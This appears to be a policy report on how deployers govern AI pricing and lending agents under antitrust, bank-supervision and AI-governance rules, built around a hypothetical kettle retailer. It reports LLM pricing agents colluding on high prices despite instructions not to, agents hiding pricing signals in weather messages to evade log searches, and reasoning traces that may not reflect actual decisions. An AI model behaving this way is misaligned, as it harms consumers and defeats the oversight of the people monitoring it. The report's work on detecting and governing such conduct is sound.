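A deployer's duties are clearer from a judgment against Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, which had used software developed by RealPage. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March, bars Greystar from using software that draws on other owners' confidential data to recommend rents. It also bars Greystar from using a model trained on such data, however old, unless the product meets the terms of RealPage's own judgment.

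For most commercial products other than RealPage's, Greystar must get a certificate of compliance from the vendor and send it to the government. It does not have to work out for itself whether a product complies. It must give 30 days' notice before it starts using a new commercial product. Every year its general counsel must swear that the company has trained its staff and obtained any certificates it needs, and staff involved in pricing or managing properties must swear that they have followed the rules on dealing with competitors. If Greystar had still been using uncertified software after 1 April 2026, the government could have had a monitor appointed at Greystar's expense.

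These duties bind only Greystar, but they are evidence that the government will accept a vendor's written assurance from a company that cannot see inside its pricing software, provided that someone at the company is responsible for obtaining it. This is practical for rental software, whose vendor chose the training data for one purpose, but less practical for an agent built on a large language model. Few developers could honestly give the retailer a similar certificate, because they would have to confirm that no other kettle seller's confidential prices were anywhere in an enormous quantity of training text.

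The judgment sets different rules for software that Greystar builds itself. The government may demand documents that show how the software is trained and how it sets prices, and may inspect the code and a plain-language description of its steps. A similar inspection of the retailer's agent would show how the program around the model works, but not why the model chose a price.

The RealPage settlement also assumes that a person considers each recommendation, or has at least set limits for accepting them automatically. It protects a landlord's right to reject a recommended rent. The retailer has the same right to reject any price its agent sets, but will rarely use that right because the agent sets 20,000 prices a day.

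### California's law on shared pricing algorithms

California has written rules on pricing software into its antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price or another commercial term, such as the quantity produced. According to Alston & Bird (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

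AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that unlawfully restrains trade. It also prohibits users and distributors from coercing someone else into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Suppose the retailer and its rival both subscribe to a service that collects kettle prices from the web and suggests a price to each. The service is a common pricing algorithm, because the definition covers public as well as confidential data, but the retailer breaks the law only if there is an agreement or coercion.

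According to the state's legislative analysis, quoted by Paul, Weiss, the bill would not affect businesses using "their own proprietary pricing tools". It is less clear how the law applies to two retailers that each write their own instructions for the same rented model, and a court would have to decide whether they are using one method or two.

An earlier version of the bill, as the California State Assembly described it, would have applied to a person who "knows or should know" certain facts about the algorithm. This test would have given companies a strong reason to question their suppliers, but the final law does not include it.

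AB 325 does make it easier to start a case. A complaint need only make an agreement plausible, without including facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every claim under the Cartwright Act, not only those involving algorithms. If a complaint survives this first stage, the claimant can usually demand the company's documents, which for the retailer could include the agent's instructions, logs and reasoning traces. Even a retailer that would have won at trial may therefore have to explain its agent's behaviour in detail.

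A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The law also created civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Britain and India

Britain's CMA has published advice that goes further than the American guidance in two ways. First, it tells businesses to make sure that rivals' confidential information does not influence their prices, even if the businesses never receive that information. Second, it says a business may be breaking the law if it could "reasonably expect" that a recommendation draws on such information, even if nobody has told it. Under this advice, a company that uses a shared pricing service should ask where the data comes from, because not having asked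 would be a weak defence.

The CMA also says businesses may need to audit the input data and statistical methods of their pricing software, including software they buy. For language models, it warns that "a traditional algorithmic audit might not be enough" and suggests testing how the model responds to differently worded instructions and explicitly telling it not to collude. Testing different wordings is sensible, since experiments have found that wording affects how these agents price. An instruction not to collude is easy to add but offers limited protection, because agents in the simulations by Riemer and colleagues colluded even when told not to.

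These are suggestions, but the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking the underlying law. It now offers leniency to businesses that report having exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and a reward of up to £250,000 to anyone who tells it about an illegal cartel. An employee at the retailer or its software supplier could earn that reward, so a company should not assume that a violation will stay secret.

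The Competition Commission of India's *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, completed in October 2025, urges companies to audit their own AI systems and includes a template for doing so. It warns that self-learning software can arrive at collusive results by itself while pursuing profit, and that this is hard to detect when the software is opaque. In the study's survey of Indian AI startups, 37% of respondents thought collusion through AI was possible. Because the figure measures opinion among companies that mostly build AI products, it is weak evidence of how often collusion happens.

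The self-audit recommended by the Competition Commission of India (CCI) covers the whole life of a system. It has six parts, starting with governance and a review of how the company designed the algorithm, according to Fox Mandal's *CCI Pushes for AI Self-Audits to Safeguard Competition*. The CCI also advises companies to trace where training data came from, though none of this is legally binding, according to Outlook Business' *Why India's Antitrust Agency Has Its Eyes On AI*. The CCI's chair, Ravneet Kaur, said in March 2026 that the audits were also meant for boards and managers, as reported in Lokmat Times' *CCI issues guidance note advising enterprises to conduct self-audits on AI tools*.

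ELP's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025) summarises a recommendation that companies should periodically review what their algorithms produce to eliminate "inadvertent collusion". This suits pricing agents particularly well because a company can review outputs without seeing the model's internals or having evidence that anyone meant to collude. However, inadvertent collusion is hard to recognise, since a high price can have other causes.

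### Where these questions fit an agent badly

Most of the American questions and much of the British advice are designed to find confidential data passing between rivals, contact between them, or an intention to fix prices, but an agent can raise prices without any of these.

The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested used rivals' prices and their own results. If those prices were posted on public websites, these inputs would satisfy the RealPage settlement, which lets software use public data and its owner's own data. Yet the CMA cites the same experiments as evidence that agents can settle on prices above the competitive level. A retailer could also pay another company to collect rivals' prices and still be using public data. Under a later judgment in the RealPage litigation, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, information does not become non-public merely because a third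 party sells it by subscription.

Limits on confidential data probably achieve more in housing than in online retail. The rent a tenant agrees to may be lower than the advertised rent, and competing landlords normally cannot see the discount. Secret discounts make it harder to keep prices high, because nobody can be sure who is undercutting whom. An online shop usually sells at the price on its website, so a rival's agent can see a price cut within hours. Even without confidential data, the agent would have nearly everything it needs to match the cut.

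Evidence of contact may be missing too. The U.S. Department of Justice asks whether a company tracks its staff's dealings with competitors, including at trade association meetings, and whether it monitors their communications. Agents that only watch each other's prices leave no such evidence, and agents that can exchange messages may disguise it. The CMA describes an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather, which a search of the logs for the word "price" would miss.

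To show intent, the complaint against RealPage relied partly on what people had said about the software's purpose. The retailer's files might contain only an instruction to maximise long-run profit, which most businesses try to do.

These questions are defensible because prosecutors wrote them to find crimes, and tacit collusion is largely lawful. A retailer with good answers has probably reduced its risk of prosecution, and asking the questions will expose a supplier that feeds it a rival's confidential prices. But a business can face consequences without breaking the law. The CMA can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without having to show that the businesses reached any understanding, even a tacit one.

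The retailer could therefore answer nearly every question well while its agent keeps the kettle's price at $50. It would have assessed the risks, involved its compliance officer, checked the data and found no contact with its rival. The question about correcting decisions that conflict with the company's values could still expose the problem, but only if the retailer had already decided which prices or pricing methods it would consider wrong, a decision the guidance leaves to the company.

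## What bank supervisors expect: validation rules and the exclusion of agents

Antitrust enforcers mostly want to know whether a company's pricing software helps it break the law, while bank supervisors worry more that a bank will rely on a model that is wrong. A bank might use one model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default and another to estimate its losses if interest rates rose, and a mistake in either could be very expensive. American supervisors have therefore published detailed advice on checking models before and after a bank starts using them.

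None of this advice binds a kettle retailer, but the retailer could borrow many of the methods. Few businesses have had as much practice as banks at testing mathematical tools that their own managers don't fully understand. However, the main American guidance now excludes the kind of agent the retailer uses.

### From the 2011 guidance to SR 26-2

For 15 years the main document was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued it in April 2011. They asked banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff check them, and review each one at least once a year. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the letter in 2017. The agencies then added more documents, including a handbook for examiners and a statement on models that look for money laundering.

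On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance contains fewer instructions. For example, the agencies let each bank decide when to run checks, and they repeatedly tell banks to match their effort to the risk.

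SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or to behave in an "unsafe or unsound" way, the usual legal ground for disciplining a bank. So an examiner should not criticise a bank merely because a validation report is missing, but a bank that risked its capital on an unvalidated model could still face disciplinary action.

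The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does unusual business.

### Which models need checking, and how much

The agencies define a model as a complex method that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories to process input data into quantitative estimates". This covers a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default from income and debts, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or a fixed rule with no such theory behind it, such as "decline anyone who missed two payments last year".

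Model risk is the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using a model. This definition fits a bank's own losses much better than harm to other people. An agent that holds the kettle at $50 makes the retailer more money, so it would look low-risk until someone sued the retailer. Other laws protect a bank's customers, but a business that borrows these methods has to add harm to customers to its list of risks.

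How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally carries more risk than one that does not. A model that predicts loan defaults could need a full review when the bank uses it for $4 billion of mortgages, but very little when the bank uses it for $3 million of staff loans. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

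An agent's materiality is easy to underestimate. The price of a single kettle doesn't matter much to the retailer, but the same agent sets the prices of all 5,000 products, so the retailer's exposure to the agent covers everything it sells.

The agencies also want banks to consider models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. If the retailer's pricing and purchasing agents run on the same language model, one update could disrupt both. The guidance covers such links among a bank's own models but not whether its competitors use the same model, which may matter more for pricing.

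These checks need people who can argue with the model's builders, a role the agencies call "effective challenge". The challengers must know enough to find faults, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence to get things changed. A junior analyst who finds an error in the chief trader's model but is ignored has not provided effective challenge. Under SR 26-2, the agencies judge validation by its rigor more than by which department the challengers sit in.

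### The footnote that leaves agents out

In the third footnote, the agencies describe generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They exclude both from the guidance, which still covers other kinds of AI. For any tool the guidance does not cover, they say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

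Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. It then adds an agent that reads each application, emails the applicant for missing payslips, looks up the score and approves or declines the loan. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent, even though the agent makes the decision.

Excluding agents can be read as sensible restraint. The agencies wrote SR 26-2 for tools that turn data into estimates, and much of it would make little sense for an agent that answers emails. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, but detailed rules for agents might be out of date within one. They could also lead banks to produce a lot of paperwork that doesn't help anyone judge whether an agent is safe. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026).

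Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that the recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for AI, but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

On the other reading, the footnote leaves a gap where banks most need advice. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 does not settle who should govern agents. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the one person, not a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The missing detail may also hold banks back. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, had described barriers created by unclear regulation in a comment to the White House on AI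 regulation. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

Supervisors seem right not to prescribe detailed tests, since nobody yet knows which tests of an agent best predict how it will behave in use. That uncertainty is a weaker reason for leaving out the basics. A bank can list its agents, put a named person in charge of each and write down what each may do, and none of this will go out of date when a new model comes out. The footnote does tell banks to govern their agents. The missing detail matters mainly for banks that weren't already planning to take these steps, because it gives them an excuse not to.

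The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They have published no timetable, according to CIMCON, a software vendor that stands to benefit if banks act before the request comes out. The request does not appear to have been issued yet.

### What examiners may ask anyway

In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six unnamed people, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Bank examiners were already visiting banks that used agents when the OCC published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

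In the title, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what the government previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. An executive order published in October 2026 introduced this usage. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as testing, privacy and vendor risk, under six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the kettle retailer.

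| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What the retailer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Which prices can it change, and can it also order stock? |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | How much could we or our customers lose before anyone noticed? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which price changes need approval? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Whose name is next to this agent? |
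| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can we go back to yesterday's prices? |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | When did we last test the off switch? |

The OCC suggests classifying an agent less by how sophisticated its technology is than by the consequences of a failure, the amount of human oversight, and "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much of the decision the bank has handed over. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 would exclude both, the first because it is only a set of rules and the second because it is generative. The OCC's approach seems better for a business with agents, because a manager can usually say what an agent can do even when nobody can explain how it works.

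Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, under which a bank may consider whether it can reverse an agent's action, how many systems the agent can reach, and how well anyone can explain its output. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene in practice. The choice can depend on volume, among other things. With 20,000 price changes a day, the retailer can have a human on the loop for most products and in the loop for only a few.

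Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that makes 50,000 payments correctly and then sends $2 million to a fraudster has been right 99.998% of the time. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If the retailer's agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 decisions, it makes one about every five days. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen decisions a day will find one about every 1,000 days.

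The OCC says the framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to assess themselves by it. But Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare answers. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, since an agent that makes bad loans creates the same kind of risk as a loan officer who does.

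Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released its own framework to help state examiners assess AI at banks and other financial companies, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the framework includes questions, lists of documents and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so the framework may apply to banks that SR 26-2 was not really meant for. It also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

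The simplest question from state supervisors is where the bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) explains that a bank that answers "nowhere" could still have to support that answer with lists of its software, its vendors and the tools it has approved, and with a log of what has lately changed on its systems. The bank may be using AI without knowing it, because an ordinary update to a supplier's software introduced it or because staff turned to tools that nobody had approved. The question is a good one for any business. The retailer knows about its pricing agent because it set the agent up, but it may not know that its warehouse software has started reordering stock by itself.

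### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in these countries have not excluded agents in the same way. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued a supervisory statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model resembles the American one but allows qualitative output, so it can cover a system that produces a written credit assessment. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based tools that affect important decisions. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility for model risk. This provides some of the accountability that American Banker's article asks for, but it makes one executive responsible for every model rather than one person responsible for each agent.

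Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. A model's autonomy is one of the factors that can raise its risk rating.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI for all financial institutions, expressly including generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a firm would list its uses of AI and judge how much each one matters by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is close to the OCC's concept of transfer of agency.

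These documents weaken the argument that agents are too new for any guidance. But they are so general that a bank that followed all of them would still have to decide how to test a particular agent.

### Validation when nobody can read the model

SR 26-2 describes validation as checking whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits are. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance lists conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the components of validation, and separately covers vendor products. The agencies do not apply any of this to agents, but the OCC's framework treats some model risk principles as potentially instructive for them, according to Morrison Foerster. The validation methods are hard to apply to agents in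 practice because they were developed for models whose equations a reviewer could read.

To assess a model's conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the choices and assumptions behind it, the data its builders selected, and the tests they ran during development. If the model is a simple one that predicts loan defaults, a reviewer can read its formula. If the formula treats higher income as a sign of greater risk, the reviewer can ask why.

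Opacity hinders this part of validation the most, because nobody can read a language model's parameters and find its assumptions about kettle buyers. But a reviewer can examine the retailer's own design choices: the agent's instructions, the records it sees, the tools it can use and the notes it keeps between decisions. A reviewer could ask why the agent needs 100 rounds of a rival's prices, or why its instructions mention long-run profit but not competition law. These questions are useful and can lead to changes, but good answers would not show that the model uses the information sensibly.

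When examining a model's theory is not practical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. Interpretability is not yet reliable enough for this, but the retailer could run a simple statistical pricing model alongside the agent and look into large differences.

However, two models can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose the retailer checked an agent that had settled on $50 against the software that reaches $50 by ignoring the rival. The two prices would match, and both would be too high. A second language model may be no better a check if its developer trained it on much the same text.

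In **outcomes analysis**, a bank compares what a model predicted with what happened. Suppose a default model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 300 defaults, and if the borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 35. If 390 default, something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed. The bank can make this comparison without knowing how the model works, so outcomes analysis is the most promising part of validation for an opaque agent.

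An agent often sets a price without making a prediction, and a price alone can't be checked for accuracy. The retailer could require the agent to forecast sales with every price and then compare the forecasts with actual sales. The forecasts could also reveal what the agent expects a rival to charge. At a price of $50, the shop sells 30 kettles a week if the rival also charges $50, but only 20 if the rival charges $40. An agent that forecasts 30 therefore expects the rival's price to stay at $50. But the forecast is more text from the same model, and the agent may not have used it to choose the price.

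Accurate forecasts would not show that the price was competitive. If both shops charge $50 and the agent correctly forecasts 30 sales each week, it passes the test every time. The agencies ask banks to judge a model's performance against its objectives and business use. An agent told to maximise long-run profit does well by that standard when it colludes, so the retailer also needs another standard.

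Lenders have a similar problem. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have, just as the retailer sees what happens at $50 but not what would have happened at $40. To find out, some lenders approve a few applicants they would normally reject. The retailer could likewise vary some prices, at some cost, to learn how customers and rivals respond.

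When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend using the model's results to assess how good the judgement was. This part of the guidance fits agents surprisingly well, because a bank cannot directly inspect how an expert or an agent reaches a decision, but it can check their record. A human expert, however, usually makes far fewer decisions and has something at stake when answering follow-up questions.

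**Ongoing monitoring.** After a model goes into use, the bank checks whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The bank sets acceptable ranges and decides in advance what to do if the model's results fall outside them. A retailer can mostly do the same with an opaque agent, because tracking prices, sales, complaints and failed actions doesn't require access to the model.

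It is harder to know whether the retailer is still monitoring the same agent. A bank's default model normally changes when the bank decides to change it, but a developer may update the retailer's rented model without being asked, and the earlier validation may then no longer apply. An agent that keeps notes between decisions can also change without an update. With six months of notes, it could behave differently from when it passed its tests in June. Morrison Foerster lists continuously updated models and non-determinism among the reasons a bank may adapt its usual checks. The retailer could repeat a fixed set of tests every week, running each test several times and starting some runs with the agent's current notes.

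**Effective challenge and vendor products.** A bank's reviewer can send a faulty model back to the colleague who built it, but the retailer's reviewer cannot make a language model's developer retrain it over strange kettle prices. The reviewer can get the retailer to change the instructions, restrict the agent, switch it off or find another supplier. Changing the instructions or restricting the agent is often enough, but the reviewer needs the authority to insist on switching it off, even when it is making money. The reviewer also needs to understand both language models and retail pricing, and a small shop may have nobody who does.

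The agencies recognise that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but they say that the principles of model risk management still apply. They expect a bank to try to understand the vendor's design, development data and performance, and to do its own monitoring and outcomes analysis. For a large language model, the least realistic of these expectations is the one about development data. Before signing a contract, a deployer can ask what the developer can reasonably provide.

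A bank that customises a vendor's model should also document, justify and evaluate its changes. This advice may be more useful for agents than for the software the agencies had in mind, because anyone can customise an agent by rewording its instructions. Changing "increase profit" to "increase long-run profit" takes a few seconds, but wording can affect how an agent competes. The retailer should therefore treat new wording in the instructions as a change to the model, record who made it and why, and run the tests again before the agent sets another price.

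## What guidance written for AI agents expects, and how the three sets of expectations compare

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued guidance for AI agents three months before the American bank agencies excluded agents from their model guidance in April 2026. IMDA's guidance is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. After hearing from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a longer version in May, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

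Bank supervisors worry mainly about incorrect numbers, while IMDA worries about agents taking harmful or unauthorized actions. It lists five things that can happen when an agent malfunctions: the agent makes a mistake, acts without authority, treats people unfairly, leaks data, or disrupts the systems it connects to.

The framework is voluntary. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance. Singapore has no legislation specifically on the use of AI, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Ordinary contract and competition laws still apply to whatever an agent does.

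### Limiting an agent before it starts

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). The kettle retailer's agent has a small action-space if it can only change prices, but a lot of autonomy if its instructions are little more than "maximise long-run profit". An agent that can browse the web and edit files but needs approval at every step has a large action-space and little autonomy.

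A business should judge the risk of each use of an agent by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. Access to sensitive data and the power to change records increase the possible damage. A failure is more likely when the task is complex, the agent is exposed to outside websites, or the supplier reveals little about its product. If the risk is still too high after the business has set limits, it should not use an agent for that task.

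Another factor is whether the business can undo what the agent did. The retailer can restore yesterday's price in seconds, but IMDA points out that a change is harder to reverse once it has led to a contract or a sale. If the agent sells 200 kettles at $2 by mistake, the retailer will notice and may try to cancel the orders, but it has no reason to refund customers if the agent charges $50 when competition would have led to $40.

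Dayos, an automation company whose experience IMDA describes, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

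This is a sensible way to sort help-desk requests, but less so price changes. A four-dollar rise on one kettle is minor, easy to reverse and hardly worth a person's time, so it would probably go in the safest group. The harm comes from thousands of such changes all pushing prices the same way, which is easy to miss when each type of action is scored separately.

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in the agent's instructions. It also recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, and no more access than its task requires. People should not be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. Under this rule, a junior buyer who may spend $5,000 could not set up a purchasing agent that spends $50,000.

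### A payroll agent with a spending ceiling

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applied these ideas to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. The agent's work includes checking expense claims and account details before the company pays its staff. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, and which expenses it may accept and up to what amount. The credential also caps the total bank transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

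Salaries and bank details stay inside a protected hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why a claim needs attention. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any the credential doesn't allow, and records each step in a log that nobody can alter.

The design protects well against a huge or forbidden payment, because the block works even if the agent reasons badly or somebody tricks it. It protects less well against a mistake inside the limits. Suppose base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%. The agent could accept $20,000 of fabricated expense claims that fit every category and cap, and the transfer would still go through. The case study describes the controls but doesn't report how often they blocked a payment or how many wrong payments got past them, so it is better evidence that a company can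 build such limits than that they are enough.

A price ceiling has the same weakness. If the retailer's software rejects any kettle price above $55, it will stop the agent from charging $500 but not from charging $50.

### Keeping people answerable

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior managers would decide what agents may be used for; product teams would build, test and monitor them; security teams would protect them; and staff who use them would follow the rules and report faults. IMDA also says people should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It accepts that nobody can continuously watch every agent at scale. An agent that makes 20,000 pricing decisions a day, for example, is too fast for a person to watch continuously.

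Approval only helps if the approver is paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, since a low rejection rate or very quick answers may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves 400 price changes in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent's proposals are good. The retailer could check by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad price and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

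IMDA also warns reviewers that an agent's reasoning trace may not faithfully explain its actions. The warning is useful because several of IMDA's other suggestions involve logging and reading that reasoning.

### Testing, monitoring and informing users

Before a business deploys an agent, IMDA recommends testing whether it completes its task accurately, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order, and handles errors and unusual situations. Testers should check every step as well as the final result, and should repeat each test, because the same input can produce different behaviour. The business should then introduce the agent gradually, for example by letting it price 50 products before 5,000.

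Once the agent is in use, the business should set alerts for events such as attempts to open forbidden files, and decide in advance which alerts can wait and which should halt the agent. It should also protect records of failures from deletion.

IMDA's advice on later changes fits pricing agents poorly. IMDA suggests that small changes, such as refining the agent's instructions, may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. But the wording of instructions can affect how agents compete, so adding a sentence to a pricing agent's instructions may matter as much as changing its model.

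The last part of the framework concerns users. Customers should know when they are dealing with an agent and whom to contact if the agent goes wrong, and staff should be trained in the agent's common failures. Staff also need to keep their own skills, because the retailer will be much less willing to switch the agent off if its pricing team hasn't set a price by hand for two years.

The May version of IMDA's guidance added a section on risks from several agents interacting, which warns that different companies' pricing agents could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. IMDA thanked Singapore's competition authority, among other agencies, for its help. However, none of the tests IMDA recommends compares an agent's prices with what competition would have produced, so a retailer could run them all and still not know whether the warning applied to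 its own agent.

### What EU law will require of some deployers

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the Singaporean framework, but its main duties for deployers cover only certain uses of AI. European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces those duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. A business that uses one must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- put trained people with enough authority in charge of overseeing it;
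- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if following the instructions may create certain risks;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

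Employers must also inform workers before using such a system at work. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

The deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions, so the quality of that monitoring depends largely on what the instructions say. If a provider warns that its lending agent becomes unreliable for applicants with irregular income, a bank knows to watch those cases. An instruction only to "monitor performance" leaves the bank to work out for itself what to watch.

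These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys start in August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons for the amendment.

A private business that already has a high-risk system running on the start date does not have to comply until the system's design changes significantly. A bank therefore has some reason to introduce a lending agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It is hard to say how long the exemption would last, because developers often replace the model underneath an agent, and a regulator could argue that a new model is a significant change in design.

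### Which economic decisions the EU rules reach

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The Act's list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems for judging individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) also lists employment decisions, so an agent that screens job applicants may be covered too.

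The list does not include ordinary retail pricing, loans to companies or car insurance. The retailer's pricing agent therefore falls outside Article 26, however many prices it sets. The retailer still has a lighter duty under the amended Act, which requires all deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

SR 26-2, the American bank guidance, excludes the agent that emails loan applicants for missing payslips and then approves or declines the loan. But the EU's AI Act would probably cover it if the applicant is an individual, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat a system with a broad purpose as high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agent would therefore not be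 exempt just because it spends most of its time writing emails.

According to Skadden, the Act exempts a listed system that is unlikely to do serious harm, such as one with no real effect on decisions. An agent that only requested missing payslips might qualify, but one that recommended an answer to a loan officer who nearly always agreed would be less likely to.

### British consumer law and American standards

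Britain's guidance applies more directly to the retailer. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but a business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

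The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, check regularly that it gives correct results and obeys consumer law, and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A business that buys an agent should check that the supplier has trained it appropriately. Customers should also know they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

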